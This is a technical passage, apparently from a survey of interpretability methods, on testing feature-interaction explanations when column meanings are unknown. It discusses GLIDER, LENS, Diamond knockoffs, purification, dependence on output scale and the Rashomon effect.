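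Correlated columns make the result harder to interpret. If two columns are nearly identical, an explanation can move credit from one to the other with almost no change in R². Selbæk and Hammer prove that when features are independent, adding up the partial dependence (PDP) curves gives the best possible sum of single-feature curves. In their experiments with independent features, SHAP did slightly worse than PDP. On 13 real datasets with correlated features, SHAP did best, and 48% of the results for methods other than PDP exceeded the supposed maximum. On such data, an analyst can't treat the unexplained share as the size of the interactions.

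Overlap between interactions also matters for other kinds of explanation. In *Do Feature Interactions Break Explainability?*, Refaeli, Elboher and colleagues (2026) study neural networks that are sums of parts, the same form that Carmichael and Scheirer use. They look for the smallest set of features that guarantees a prediction however the other features vary within a given range. They prove that finding this set can be as hard as it is for an unrestricted network, even when no part exceeds a fixed size. The problem becomes manageable if interactions are few and overlap little. Carmichael and Scheirer's test models are close to this easier case, so good results on them are weak evidence about models with many overlapping interactions.

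An analyst can avoid the inference by using a model that is a sum of parts for the real task. Refaeli and colleagues found that such networks were much more accurate with interactions than with main effects alone. Each part gives the exact contribution of its group of columns, so the analyst doesn't have to estimate it with LIME or SHAP. The analyst still has to decide which columns should share a part, which is difficult without knowing what they mean.

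## Testing interactions found in anonymized data

An analyst who does not know which columns should share a part can look for interactions in a black-box model trained on the same data. *Feature Interaction Interpretability* (Tsang, Cheng and colleagues, 2020) introduced GLIDER, which does this for models that predict whether a person will click on an online advertisement. The paper applied GLIDER to Criteo, a dataset of 45.8 million records and 39 columns with hidden meanings, and to Avazu, which has 40.4 million records and 23 columns, many with readable names such as device_ip and hour. GLIDER treated both datasets the same way, so comparing them gives some idea of what readable names add.

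### How GLIDER finds interactions

Tsang and colleagues first trained AutoInt, a neural network that had the best published results on these data at the time. GLIDER then took 1,000 validation rows and did the following for each:

1. Make thousands of copies of the row, switch randomly chosen columns "off" in each copy, and run AutoInt on the copies.
2. Train a small neural network to predict AutoInt's output from which columns are on.
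3. Apply Neural Interaction Detection, the weight-reading method described earlier, to the small network.
4. Keep the top-ranked groups of columns for as long as adding them to a simple regression improves its predictions of AutoInt's output.

Finally, GLIDER counted how many of the 1,000 rows each group appeared in. The whole procedure took less than an hour on one server and did not use column names.

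Tsang and colleagues supported the interactions they found with three kinds of evidence that do not require knowing what the columns mean. The same interactions recur across rows, building them into other models improves predictions, and adding them to a simple local approximation of a model makes the approximation more accurate.

### Repetition across rows

The most frequent group appeared in 691 of the 1,000 rows on Criteo and in 525 on Avazu. Tsang and colleagues compared these counts with what a detector would produce by picking groups at random. Considering only pairs and trios, a top count above 25 on Criteo or above 71 on Avazu would be significant at the 5% level. Criteo's threshold is lower at least partly because its 39 columns form 9,880 pairs and trios, while Avazu's 23 columns form only 2,024, so random picks coincide less often on Criteo.

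A high count easily rules out random selection, but a detector that named the two most influential columns in every row could also reach a count of 1,000, whether or not those columns interacted. The rows also share one model and one way of switching columns off. Switching off a categorical column replaces the numbers the network has learned for the category with zeros, which may not correspond to any real category. If AutoInt responds oddly to these zeros, it may do so in every row. Tsang and colleagues list false interactions caused by unrealistic altered rows as a problem for future work. A high count is therefore good evidence that AutoInt responds consistently to this procedure, but weak evidence about what makes people click.

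Repetition across separately trained models is stronger evidence. *Beyond Interaction Scores* (Gao and Sun, 2026) proposes LENS, a method that trains two models with the same algorithm on separate parts of the data and measures how much of each interaction in the first model reappears in the second. In one split of a French motor insurance dataset, vehicle age and vehicle brand had the strongest interaction in the first model, and the second model reproduced 78% of the pattern. The interaction between vehicle age and region ranked fifth, but the second model reproduced only 3% of it. Each model had learned its own regional corrections for new cars, based on a few hundred to a few thousand cars per region. A pattern like this could easily recur in hundreds of rows of a single model.

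Two models can still share a mistake if the algorithm makes the same error on both samples. LENS therefore also rejects an interaction if the part the second model reproduces is less than 2% of the standard deviation of the predictions.

### What the names added

On Avazu, people can interpret the results. The most frequent group consists of device_ip and hour. Tsang and colleagues explain it by time zones, since the hour is in UTC, an IP address identifies a user, and a user's clicking habits depend on local time. They also find it sensible that device_id interacts with app_id, because advertisers target people according to the app they are using. These explanations came after the results, so they are better evidence that the interactions are plausible than that they are faithful to AutoInt.

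The names also give reasons for doubt. The pair site_id and site_domain appeared in 194 rows, but a site and its domain presumably carry much of the same information. If so, a model's output may hardly change when one column is off but change a lot when both are. This counts as an interaction in the model even if clicks depend only on the site.

The list also contains fewer separate findings than it appears to. Five of Avazu's ten most frequent groups contain both device_ip and hour, alone or with other columns. An analyst doesn't need to know what the columns mean to see this kind of overlap.

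### Better predictions in other models

To build an interaction into another model, GLIDER creates a cross feature, a new column with one category for each combination of values in the original columns. It first cuts numeric columns into at most 100 bins. Combinations that occur 100 times or fewer in a million training rows share one default category. Tsang and colleagues added 40 cross features for Criteo and 10 for Avazu, using validation data to choose these numbers.

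The new columns increased the number of parameters by 5% to 17% on Criteo, so a model might improve only because it is larger. In an appendix, Tsang and colleagues therefore enlarged the original models to about the same size by using longer embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent categories inside a network. They did not do this for Avazu, where the new columns added at most 2.5%. The table shows the AUC on test data.

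| Model | Criteo, original | Criteo, enlarged | Criteo, with GLIDER | Avazu, original | Avazu, with GLIDER |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wide&Deep | 0.8069 | 0.8072 | 0.8080 | 0.7794 | 0.7795 |
| DeepFM | 0.8079 | 0.8080 | 0.8097 | 0.7792 | 0.7795 |
| Deep&Cross | 0.8076 | 0.8081 | 0.8086 | 0.7791 | 0.7792 |
| xDeepFM | 0.8084 | 0.8088 | 0.8097 | 0.7785 | 0.7787 |
| AutoInt | 0.8083 | 0.8087 | 0.8090 | 0.7774 | 0.7773 |

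DeepFM improved most on Criteo, with a gain of 0.0018. This means it correctly ordered about 18 more of every 10,000 pairs of a clicked and an unclicked advertisement. The gain is small, but researchers who work on Criteo regard 0.001 as worthwhile. Enlarging DeepFM gained only 0.0001, so the added size explains little of the improvement. For AutoInt, the larger embeddings alone accounted for 0.0004 of the 0.0007 gain.

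On Avazu, no model gained more than 0.0003, which is about as much as results varied between training runs, and AutoInt did slightly worse. The prediction results therefore gave almost no support to the interactions that people could read and found sensible, but some support to the unreadable ones on Criteo. The Avazu interactions could still be real, because a model that has already learned that clicks depend jointly on device_ip and hour would gain nothing from a new column for the combination. Criteo also received four times as many cross features, so the gains on the two datasets are not directly comparable.

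A gain does not prove that a particular interaction is real, either. Neither the main experiments nor the appendices include a control with randomly chosen groups of columns. A fair control would cross 40 such groups, with the same sizes and similar numbers of categories. Without one, it is unclear how much of the gain comes from the groups GLIDER selected and how much from cross features in general. For example, 14 of the 40 Criteo cross features contain a numeric column, and cutting that column into bins may help a model fit the column's main effect.

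Gao and Sun observed a problem of this kind with FAST, a method that adds pairs of columns to a model made of main effects. They used validation error to choose how many pairs to keep, up to a limit of 20. On simulated data with 50 columns and three true interactions, FAST kept 20 pairs in every run, so 85% of its list was false. In 83% of the false pairs, one column had a main effect, and the pair term helped to fit a curve that the main-effects model had not fully captured. Deep networks such as DeepFM can fit curves by themselves, so the problem may be smaller for GLIDER, but confirming this would require the missing control.

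### A better local fit

Gains on test data are evidence about the process that produced the clicks. To check whether detected interactions also describe a model, Tsang and colleagues compared two local approximations of it. One was a LIME-style linear regression on rows with columns switched on or off. The other added small neural networks, one per detected interaction, until the fit stopped improving. They measured how well each approximation predicted the original model's output on new altered rows.

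The interactions cut the mean squared error from 0.080 to 0.004 for a model that predicts the sentiment of sentences, and from 1.9 to 0.9 for an image classifier. The error halved for a DNA model and fell by about 70% for a model of a graph. In these altered rows, a column is either on or off, so a linear term captures its main effect completely. Any further improvement must come from joint effects, which makes this evidence easier to interpret than a gain in AUC. The evidence still depends on what "off" means, and GLIDER selects interactions using the same kind of altered rows, so the circularity objection to perturbation tests also applies.

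Tsang and colleagues did not report this test for the advertising models, although it is the most direct test of whether the Criteo interactions describe AutoInt. The evidence for those interactions is therefore only that they recur and improve predictions.

### A test with outside knowledge

The DNA model predicts where the protein MYC binds. Biologists already knew that CACGTG was a standard binding sequence, so Tsang and colleagues could check whether the detector found an interaction among these six letters. It did in 97.3% of the 187 places where the sequence appeared in the test data. This supports both the model and the detector, because either could have failed. But the figure covers only those places, and Tsang and colleagues do not say how often the detector reported interactions among six neighbouring letters elsewhere.

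In their simulations with the function x₁x₂ + x₃ + … + x₁₀, the detector ranked the correct pair first in nearly every explanation of two kinds of neural network, but in only about 30% of explanations of an XGBoost model. When they made the interaction ten times as strong, the detector was always right. The method may therefore miss weak interactions in some models, and an analyst of the Criteo data has no known pattern like CACGTG to check against.

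### Knockoffs

Repetition, AUC and local fit leave open how many of the 40 Criteo interactions are likely to be wrong. Knockoffs are a way to estimate this from the data. A knockoff is an artificial copy of a real column that, like a probe, adds no information about the label. Unlike a plain probe, it also copies the correlations among the real columns. If each column has a knockoff, then

- swapping any set of columns with their knockoffs must leave the joint distribution of all the columns unchanged, and
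- the knockoffs must tell nothing about the label that the real columns do not already tell.

An analyst can satisfy the second condition by generating the knockoffs without looking at the labels. The first is harder, because it requires a good model of how all the columns vary together.

To select single columns, the analyst trains a model on the real columns and the knockoffs together. Let Wⱼ be the importance of column j minus the importance of its knockoff. For a useless column, Wⱼ is as likely to be negative as positive, so the number of strongly negative values estimates how many useless columns have strongly positive ones. The analyst finds the smallest cut-off t for which

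(1 + number of columns with W ≤ −t) / (number of columns with W ≥ t) ≤ q

and keeps the columns with W ≥ t. If 30 columns lie above t and two lie below −t, the ratio is 3/30, or 0.1. Here q is the target for the false discovery rate, the share of false discoveries that the procedure produces on average.

Enkhbayar (2025), in *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?*, applied this to features without names. A sparse autoencoder splits the internal activity of a language model into thousands of numbered units whose meanings are not known in advance. Enkhbayar tested which of one autoencoder's 512 most active units help to tell positive film reviews from negative ones. With q = 0.1, the method selected 129, and the paper lists the best ones only by number, starting with 8905.

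Enkhbayar concludes that at most 10% of the 129 are false, but the guarantee covers only the average over many repetitions. It also requires that swapping a unit with its knockoff leave the distribution of the data unchanged. Enkhbayar drew the knockoffs from a Gaussian distribution, so they would almost never be exactly zero. Unit 26371, the third on the list, is active for only 5% of the sentences, so swapping it with its knockoff would visibly change the data.

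### From single columns to interactions

*DeepROCK* (Chen, Noble and Lu, 2023) adapted knockoffs to pairs of columns in neural networks. *Error-controlled non-additive interaction discovery in machine learning models* (Chen, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) extended the approach to other models, including tree ensembles, with a method called Diamond.

Both methods have to solve a problem with interaction scores. Many scores are higher for two columns that are each important, even if the columns do not interact. Knockoffs have no predictive value, so pairs that contain one tend to score lower than false pairs of important real columns, and an analyst who compares them will underestimate the errors. DeepROCK divides each pair's score by the geometric mean of the two columns' separate importances:

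calibrated score(i, j) = |interaction(i, j)| / √|importance(i) · importance(j)|

Diamond instead predicts each pair's interaction score from the importance of its two columns and keeps the part of the score that the prediction does not explain.

Diamond then counts the pairs above a cut-off. Let K be the number that contain at least one knockoff and KK the number that contain two. When two irrelevant columns score highly by chance, each may equally well be real or a knockoff. For every pair of two knockoffs, one would therefore expect one false pair of real columns and two mixed pairs. This accounts for 3·KK of the pairs with knockoffs. The other K − 3·KK join a relevant column to a knockoff, and there should be about as many false pairs that join a relevant column to an irrelevant real one. The estimated number of false pairs is then

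KK + (K − 3·KK) = K − 2·KK

If 20 real pairs lie above the cut-off, K is 5 and KK is 1, the estimate is three false pairs, or 15%.

This calculation leaves out false pairs in which both columns matter but do not interact with each other. Diamond relies on its score correction to remove them.

### How well Diamond controls errors

Chen and colleagues tested Diamond on the ten invented functions from Neural Interaction Detection, but with 30 columns, only ten of which affect the outcome. The false discovery rate stayed below the 20% target for all the types of model they tried, but not when they left out the score correction.

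They also report that Diamond kept errors under control with deliberately bad knockoffs, made by shuffling each column separately. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because they drew the values of all 30 columns at random from the same range, apparently without correlations between columns. Shuffling such columns produces nearly valid knockoffs. In a table with correlated columns, shuffling would destroy the correlations that knockoffs have to copy.

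Gao and Sun, whose method LENS competes with Diamond, ran Diamond's official code. On the same ten functions, 7% to 10% of its discoveries were false, which confirms the original result. Diamond did much worse on data with only main effects. With 50 columns, it reported at least one interaction in 90% of runs with XGBoost and 65% of runs with a neural network. Every interaction reported on such data is false, so these percentages are also the false discovery rates, against a target of 20%.

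In 96% of XGBoost's false pairs, both columns had main effects. The model had fitted a small part of the two curved main effects as an interaction between the columns. The knockoffs have no main effects, so they produced nothing comparable. Diamond's count leaves out these false pairs. The ten benchmark functions all contain interactions, so the original simulations did not cover this case.

LENS reported a pair in only 7 of 120 XGBoost runs on data without interactions. But when two columns had noisy copies, the model used the copies for part of the true interaction, so LENS usually returned the true pair along with two pairs that interact only in the fitted model. Diamond made fewer false discoveries on these data but missed the true pair in 45% of XGBoost runs.

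### Results on real data

To check interactions found in real data, Chen and colleagues had to rely on column names. In data on 442 people with diabetes, Diamond found an interaction between body-mass index and triglycerides in three kinds of model, but two different pairs in a transformer model. Chen and colleagues support the first result with research linking high values of both features to a higher risk of diabetes, but two separate main effects would produce the same pattern. In survival data on 14,407 Americans, Diamond found an interaction between sex and blood sedimentation rate. Earlier research matches this result better, since it had found that sex changes how strongly the rate is associated with death.

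The best check used DNA sequences from fruit-fly embryos, for which biologists have a list of proteins known to interact. Three of Diamond's top five pairs were on the list with a neural network or tree models, and all five were with the transformer. Chen and colleagues had already run DeepROCK on the same data, with a target of 10% false pairs and two different interaction scores. One score gave 17 pairs, of which nine were on the list, three had support from a database of experiments, and five had no direct support. The other gave 14 pairs, of which seven were on the list, four had support from the database, and three had no direct support. At the 10% target, one or two false pairs would be expected in each set.

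The list of known interactions is incomplete, so the remaining pairs may be real. In both studies, the researchers explain these pairs as transitive effects: if protein A interacts with B, and B with C, then A and C may appear to interact. They acknowledge that Diamond cannot distinguish such pairs from direct interactions. The explanation is also flexible enough to fit many false pairs.

### What an error rate guarantees without names

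Suppose Diamond returned 40 pairs from the Criteo data with a target false discovery rate of 20%. If its assumptions hold, a list of this length would contain at most about eight false pairs on average, though this one could contain more. The guarantee doesn't identify the false pairs, and an analyst who doesn't know what the columns mean has no independent way to look for them.

*Estimating the local false discovery rate under an unknown symmetric null* (2026) points out that some discoveries can be much less reliable than the list as a whole. For example, a list of 40 pairs with a false discovery rate of 20% might contain 30 strong pairs that each have a 5% chance of being false and ten weak ones that each have a 65% chance. The weak pairs are then more likely false than real. An analyst who wants to act on a single interaction should therefore choose one far above the cut-off.

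The list can also change between runs, because the knockoffs are random. *Network knockoffs* (2026) describes this as a drawback of the method and cites work that combines the results of many runs. An expert who could read the columns might have reasons to prefer one list over another, but when the columns are coded, it makes sense to repeat the procedure and report how often each pair appears. As with GLIDER, a pair that appears every time may still result from an error that every run shares.

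An analyst can generate knockoffs without knowing the columns' names, but needs an accurate model of their joint distribution. Criteo's categorical columns have almost a million distinct categories in total, far more than the clinical and biological tables on which Chen and colleagues tested Diamond. *High-Dimensional Statistics* (2026) lists how reliable knockoffs are when the distribution is unknown or wrongly specified among current research questions. An analyst can at least look for obvious failures by swapping some columns with their knockoffs in some rows and training a classifier to recognize those rows. If the classifier can also recognize swapped rows in new data, the knockoffs are not valid.

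As with probes, even a valid error rate describes findings about the data-generating process and does not measure how faithfully the scores describe the fitted model. It also cannot show that an interaction has the meaning a reader might hope for. If a faulty server had recorded some clicks twice at certain hours, an interaction between server and hour would count as a true discovery even though it came from a recording error.

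## Where interactions fail as ground truth

Even a list of interactions with no false entries can be a poor standard for judging explanations. Whether two columns interact depends on how someone chose to represent the columns and the output. An explanation can also get every interaction right and still be badly wrong.

### Mixed columns

Coding each column separately doesn't change which features interact, as long as each code is one-to-one. If a model computes p(x₁) + q(x₂) and the owner replaces the two columns with codes a01 and a02, the output is still a function of a01 plus a function of a02, because each code determines the original value. The same argument works in reverse, so coding can't hide an interaction either. In *Purifying Interaction Effects with the Functional ANOVA*, Lengerich, Tan and colleagues (2020) prove a related result, that reordering a column's categories leaves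 its interaction effects unchanged. Second-order differences also keep their size, since they compare the same four outputs, but mixed derivatives are slopes, so they change when the owner rescales a column.

A code that merges values is less safe because it can create an interaction. Suppose the label equals x₁, which can be 0, 1 or 2, and the owner gives 1 and 2 the same code. Among the rows with that code, suppose the label averages 1.9 when another column b is 1 and 1.1 when b is 0. Where x₁ is 0, the label is 0 whatever b is. The best possible predictor from the code and b then has a second-order difference of 1.9 − 1.1 − 0 + 0 = 0.8 between them, although the label depends on x₁ alone.

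Mixing columns changes the interactions even when no information is lost. Take two standardized columns with a positive correlation. Their principal components are always

u = (x₁ + x₂)/√2 and v = (x₁ − x₂)/√2

and multiplying out gives

x₁·x₂ = (u² − v²)/2

x₁² − x₂² = 2uv

The product x₁·x₂ is an interaction between the original columns, but in the components it is a function of u plus a function of v, with no interaction between them. Conversely, the difference of squares, x₁² − x₂², has no interaction between the original columns but is purely an interaction between the components.

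Rotating the columns doesn't create interactions in a linear model, because a weighted sum of the original columns is also a weighted sum of the rotated components. It does in most other additive models. For a model p(x₁) + q(x₂) and components u = (x₁ + x₂)/√2 and v = (x₁ − x₂)/√2, the mixed derivative with respect to u and v is (p″(x₁) − q″(x₂))/2. This is zero everywhere only if p″ and q″ equal the same constant, so nearly every curved main effect turns into an interaction. Rotation can also remove interactions, and for any quadratic function some rotation removes all of them.

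In the European card data, an interaction between V2 and V3 could therefore come from two original columns that interact or from a single column with a curved effect. This interaction is still a property of a model that takes V2 and V3 as inputs, and an analyst can compare it with an explanation of that model in terms of V2 and V3, but it doesn't show which of the bank's original columns interact. The publishers left the Amount column out of the PCA. If Amount interacts with any component, it must also interact with at least one hidden column, although outsiders can't tell which.

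Kulatilleke (2022), in *Challenges and Complexities in Machine Learning based Credit Card Fraud Detection*, measured how this encoding affects accuracy. The original columns of the European data are secret, so the study used open records of 30,000 Taiwanese card customers with 23 features, 22% of whom belong to the class to be predicted. Kulatilleke trained 15 types of classifier on the raw columns and on all 23 principal components, then repeated the experiment after removing enough positive cases to reduce their share to 2%. The classifiers were compared by F1 score, which combines the share of alarms that are correct with the share of positive cases found.

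When 22% of the examples were positive, logistic regression, a linear support vector machine and two other classifiers had identical F1 scores on both versions of the data. A random forest, AdaBoost and a nearest-neighbour classifier did slightly worse on the components. When 2% were positive, a decision tree did worse on the components and gradient boosting did better, while some classifiers produced no usable score. For the three best classifiers, F1 peaked at about 15 components and then fell slightly. Kulatilleke concludes that the encoding does not significantly degrade performance.

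The equal accuracy was partly guaranteed, because keeping all 23 components loses no information and a linear model can compute the same weighted sums from the components as from the original features. Trees split on one column at a time, so they are more sensitive to which columns they get. Kulatilleke did not measure interactions, and equal accuracy is no evidence that the transformation preserved them, since a model can predict as well from u and v as from x₁ and x₂ and have a completely different interaction structure.

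### The scale of the output

Interactions also depend on the scale of the model's output. Many classifiers compute log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), and then convert them to a probability p. Suppose the log-odds of fraud are −3 + 2a + 2b, where a and b are each 0 or 1. The table shows the four possible predictions on three scales.

| Scale | Neither | Only a | Only b | Both | Second-order difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
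| Log-odds | −3 | −1 | −1 | 1 | 0 |
| Probability | 0.047 | 0.269 | 0.269 | 0.731 | 0.24 |
| Logarithm of the probability | −3.05 | −1.31 | −1.31 | −0.31 | −0.74 |

The interaction is absent on the first scale, positive on the second and negative on the third. If an evaluator measures interactions in log-odds and the explanation describes probabilities, a correct explanation will fail. For this reason, *Interaction Testing in Variation Analysis* (2024) defines the absence of interaction separately for differences in the outcome, log-risks and log-odds.

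The same thing happens in ordinary regression. *Linear Model and Extensions* (2024) simulates 1,000 rows in which the outcome is the exponential of x₁ + x₂ plus noise. The coefficient on the product x₁·x₂ is indistinguishable from zero in a regression for the logarithm of the outcome (−0.018, p = 0.57), but it is significant in a regression for the outcome itself.

People usually choose a scale based on what the outcome measures. *Choosing statistical models to assess biological interaction as a departure from additivity* (Thompson and Zhao, 2023) reports a consensus among epidemiologists that a biological interaction is a departure from additive effects. In its textbook example, logistic and log-binomial regression, which both use multiplicative scales, detect no interaction, so researchers have to calculate the departure from additivity separately. Gao and Sun tested the French motor insurance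 data on the logarithm of the claim rate because insurers' tariffs are additive on that scale. *Interpretation of interaction* (2007) warns against choosing a scale just because it makes an interaction vanish. Taking the cube root of an outcome might do that, but it may be a poor basis for interpretation unless the outcome represents a volume. An analyst who doesn't know what the label measures can't judge whether a scale suits it.

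Some interactions remain on every outcome scale. *Interpretation of interaction* calls an interaction removable if some transformation of the outcome makes the effects additive, and notes that no transformation can do this when an effect reverses direction. If a treatment helps men and harms women on average, no rescaling will make its effect the same for both. An analyst can look for such reversals in an unnamed column x7 by checking whether raising it raises the output in some contexts and lowers it in others. Where there is no reversal, the analyst should at least measure the interaction and compute the explanation on the same scale, and report that scale.

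### One model, several decompositions

With the columns and the output scale fixed, an analyst can still write a model as a sum of parts in more than one way, as noted earlier, and even the sign of a main effect can change. Consider the model

f = 4·V2·V3 − V2

which also equals

f = 4·V2·(V3 − ½) + V2

The main effect of V2 lowers the output by 1 in the first formula and raises it by 1 in the second. An evaluator who took the main effects from one formula would mark an explanation based on the other as wrong.

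Lengerich and colleagues remove the ambiguity by defining a pure interaction as the variation that no smaller set of features can explain. Their algorithm, purification, starts from a table that gives the interaction's value for each pair of feature values.

1. Average each row of the table, weighting each cell by how common that combination is.
2. Subtract the average from the row and add it to the main effect of the corresponding feature.
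3. Do the same for the columns of the table.
4. Repeat until every row and column averages zero.

For larger interactions, the algorithm moves averages from three-way interactions to pairwise ones, then to main effects, and finally into a constant. Predictions never change, because the algorithm adds to one table whatever it subtracts from another. One pass is enough when the weights are equal. Otherwise the algorithm repeats the process, and the amount left to move shrinks quickly.

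In the example, let V2 and V3 be independent coin tosses with values 0 and 1. The table for 4·V2·V3 is 4 where both are 1 and 0 elsewhere. The row for V2 = 1 averages 2, so 2 moves into the main effect of V2, which changes from −1 to +1. This leaves −2 and 2 in that row. The columns now average −1 and 1, which move into the main effect of V3. The remaining interaction is 1 where V2 and V3 are equal and −1 where they differ.

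The main effect of V2 depends on how often V3 is 1. It is +1 when V3 is 1 in half the rows. If V3 is 1 in only 10% of rows, the average for V2 = 1 is 0.4 and the main effect becomes −0.6. Both values are correct, because each is the average effect of V2 over a particular mix of rows. The second-order difference is 4 in both cases, so an analyst can trust the finding that V2 and V3 interact, but has to state the distribution before comparing the size or even the sign of main effects.

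Lengerich and colleagues weighted combinations of feature values in three ways: equally, by their frequency in the training data, and by a compromise between the two. For models trained on the COMPAS data, the choice considerably changed the strength of the main effects. For deaths in intensive care, it changed the risk curve for blood urea nitrogen, which takes part in many interactions. It hardly affected the curve for age when the model had fitted main effects before interactions. They consider the true distribution of the data the right choice, but an analyst has to estimate it, which is hard with many columns because most combinations are rare or absent.

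They also purified a model of Californian house prices. Before purification, the interaction of latitude and longitude put the most expensive property in the Pacific Ocean. Purification removed this error, which came from the influence of Los Angeles and San Francisco. If the columns had been named x7 and x8, an analyst could have noticed that the high values lay where the data had no rows, but could not have known that this area was ocean.

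Benchmarks can go wrong in the same way when researchers take the correct answer directly from a formula. Lengerich and colleagues re-examined a study that concluded that random forests are poor at finding interactions. One of its five designs was supposed to contain only an interaction, but after purification it also had main effects. The "synergistic" design had an interaction of the same strength as that design, but its main effects were three times as large. They conclude more optimistically from the same results that forests find an interaction more easily when its features also have strong main effects.

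Gao and Sun similarly checked the ten invented functions used to test Neural Interaction Detection and Diamond. The benchmark counts two columns as interacting if they appear in the same term of the formula. Of the 104 pairs that meet this rule, 40 have an average interaction smaller than 2% of the standard deviation of the function's output. Two of these 40 don't interact at all, since their terms reduce to sums over the range of the data. The other 38 come from splitting larger interactions into pairs. A detector that correctly leaves out the two non-interacting pairs gets a lower score for doing so.

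### Interactions created by fitting

Spurious interactions can come from constraints on the model as well as from chance patterns in the training data. In an example adapted from Gao and Sun, the data-generating process is 4a + 2b, where a and b are independent coin tosses, and the model is a decision tree with only three leaves. The best tree splits on a first, then uses its remaining split on b where a is 1. It predicts 1 when a is 0, 4 when only a is 1, and 6 when both are 1. Its second-order difference is 6 − 4 − 1 + 1 = 2, while that of the process is zero. Retraining the tree on new data would produce the same interaction.

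Correlated columns make such errors more likely. *Visualizing Variable Importance and Variable Interaction Effects in Machine Learning Models* (2021) demonstrates this with a random forest and 1,000 synthetic rows. The formula for the target includes 10x₄ + 5x₅, so these two columns do not interact. When the researchers replaced x₅ with 0.3x₅ + 0.7x₄, the correlation between the two columns rose to about 0.92 and a moderate interaction appeared between them. The researchers had measured interactions using Friedman's H-statistic without its denominator. Dropping the denominator removes most false interactions among irrelevant columns, but it did not remove this one.

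They blame bias in the partial dependence curves. When two columns almost always rise together, few rows have one high and the other low, yet computing the H-statistic requires running the model on those combinations. A forest has little training data there and cannot predict values beyond those it was trained on, so its effects are no longer additive. *REPID* (2022) likewise shows that both the numerator and the denominator of the H-statistic depend on how the two columns vary together.

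The same problem probably occurs in real data. In a forest that predicts how many students enrol at American colleges, the strongest interactions were between applications received, applicants accepted and the number of full-time undergraduates. These three columns are highly correlated, and plots of their joint effects showed no clear interaction, so the researchers judged the high scores likely to be spurious. An analyst with unnamed columns could do the same check, which needs only a scatter plot and the model's predictions.

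For tree models, *Predictive learning via rule ensembles* proposes making spurious interactions harder to learn. At each split, the training procedure normally picks the column that most improves the predictions. The modified procedure multiplies the improvement by a factor κ > 1 for any column already used higher up on the same branch. A curved effect of x7 then tends to produce several splits on x7 instead of a split on x7 followed by one on its near-copy x12. The analyst chooses the largest κ that does not make predictions on held-out data worse. The resulting model's interactions are closer to those of the process that generated the data, but because it is a new model, they are not ground truth for explanations of the original one.

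Another remedy is to measure interactions only close to real data rows. *SAILS* (2026) uses local effects, which are the changes in the output when a feature moves slightly from its current value. In its simulations, the method detected interactions reliably when features were correlated, and it correctly classified an irrelevant feature as non-interacting even though that feature was strongly correlated with the one under study. Interactions of three or more features slightly raised the number of false alarms.

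Requiring interactions to be strong can remove false pairs, but it also removes many true ones. In the earlier test with noisy copies, XGBoost's false pairs had about a seventh of the true pair's strength. Gao and Sun could remove nearly all of them by rejecting interactions whose strength was below 10% of the spread of the predictions, but the same rule also rejected 84% of the true benchmark pairs above the 2% level. A neural network trained on the same correlated data relied on the copies much less, and LENS then returned only the true pair in 56 of 60 runs. Gao and Sun suggest that comparing different types of model might expose false pairs, but they have not tested this.

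### Equally accurate models

Comparing types of model is also difficult because models can predict equally well and still contain different interactions. This is an example of the Rashomon effect, in which many good models exist for the same data. Rudin, Zhong and colleagues (2024) illustrate it in *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models* with FICO's data on home-equity credit. A decision tree with seven leaves, which they describe as relying only on interactions, was right about 72% of the time on test data, compared with 72.3% for an additive model with 11 features and no interactions.

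Purification makes this contrast less extreme. A tree that splits on x7 and then on x12 also has main effects, and moving them out of the interaction tables with Lengerich and colleagues' algorithm could leave only small interactions. But these would not usually be zero, as the three-leaf tree shows, so an evaluator who used the tree's interactions as ground truth would wrongly reject a perfect explanation of the additive model.

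Models trained on the same data can also differ in which features matter. Rudin and colleagues scrambled one column at a time in models trained on the FICO data and measured how much the loss rose. Scrambling the column for the share of available credit in use raised the loss by 23% for logistic regression but did not raise it for a two-layer additive model. *CASHomon Sets* (2026) found on every dataset it considered that the type of model can substantially change which features matter most, although it did not examine interactions.

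Gao and Sun's results on the same credit data suggest that the interactions vary so much because they contribute little to accuracy, so training does little to favor one set over another. XGBoost was no better than an additive model, and adding all 253 pairs to the additive model made its predictions considerably worse. LENS kept two pairs on average, but seldom the same two on different splits of the data. The overlap between the lists (shared pairs divided by all pairs on either list) averaged only 0.05. On the Taiwanese credit data, LENS kept about five pairs and the overlap was 0.21.

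One response is to examine many good models instead of one. *Practical Attribution Guidance for Rashomon Sets* (Li, Barnard and Deng, 2024) defines a Rashomon set as all models whose loss is at most 1 + ε times that of a reference model, where ε is a small tolerance. Nobody can list every such model, so they sample them by altering the reference model's inputs while keeping its loss within the limit. On a synthetic problem with known answers, they found that considering a set of models can help get closer to the true attributions.

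For an analyst working with unnamed columns, a pair of features that interacts in every good model is better evidence about the data-generating process than a pair that interacts in only one, but it is no better for testing whether an explanation is faithful to a particular model. If a bank uses one model to reject applicants, an explanation of that model has to match its interactions, even if no other good model has them.

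### Errors in main effects

Even if an analyst has measured the interactions of the right model, on the right scale and without error, a test based on them leaves much of the model's behavior unchecked. Additive models are the extreme case because they have no interactions. For these models, the test can catch an explanation that falsely reports an interaction, but any explanation that reports none will pass, however wrong its main effects are.

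Models with interactions have the same problem. Consider a model and an explanation that lists both main effects and interactions:

model: 5a − 3b + 2ab

explanation: −5a + 3b + 2ab

The explanation reverses both main effects and gets the interaction exactly right. When a and b are both 1, the model's output is 4 and the explanation gives 0. Yet the second-order difference is 2 for both, because main effects cancel out of it. If h is any function of the first feature alone, its contribution is

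h(with) − h(with) − h(without) + h(without) = 0

Gao and Sun prove the corresponding result for LENS. Adding any functions of single features to a model changes neither its interaction scores nor the share of each interaction that a second model reproduces. This property is useful for detecting interactions, because strong main effects cannot hide them, but it is a weakness in a test of explanations.

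How much a test of interactions misses depends on the model. In the earlier example of 2·V1 + 4·V2·V3 with coin-toss inputs, main effects account for three quarters of the variation in the output. On the French insurance data, adding the 12 pairs that LENS kept to a plain additive model closed 45% of its accuracy gap with XGBoost, so interactions mattered there. On the two credit datasets, the plain additive model predicted as well as XGBoost, so the test would miss almost everything that made the predictions accurate.

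Tests that use averages over a dataset can also miss interactions. In the model x₁·x₂·x₃, let x₃ be 1 or −1 with equal probability, independently of the others. The interaction between x₁ and x₂ is then positive in half the rows and negative in the other half, so it averages to zero, and both the H-statistic and LENS give the pair a score of zero. Measuring second-order differences row by row would reveal the interaction.

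Testing main effects separately would remedy their neglect. An analyst can change one column at a time and compare the model's response with the explanation, without knowing what the column means. MatchEffects also covers main effects, although it accepts any division of credit within a group. The one-column test needs replacement values, so it has the weaknesses of other perturbation tests, but it would detect the reversed explanation above.

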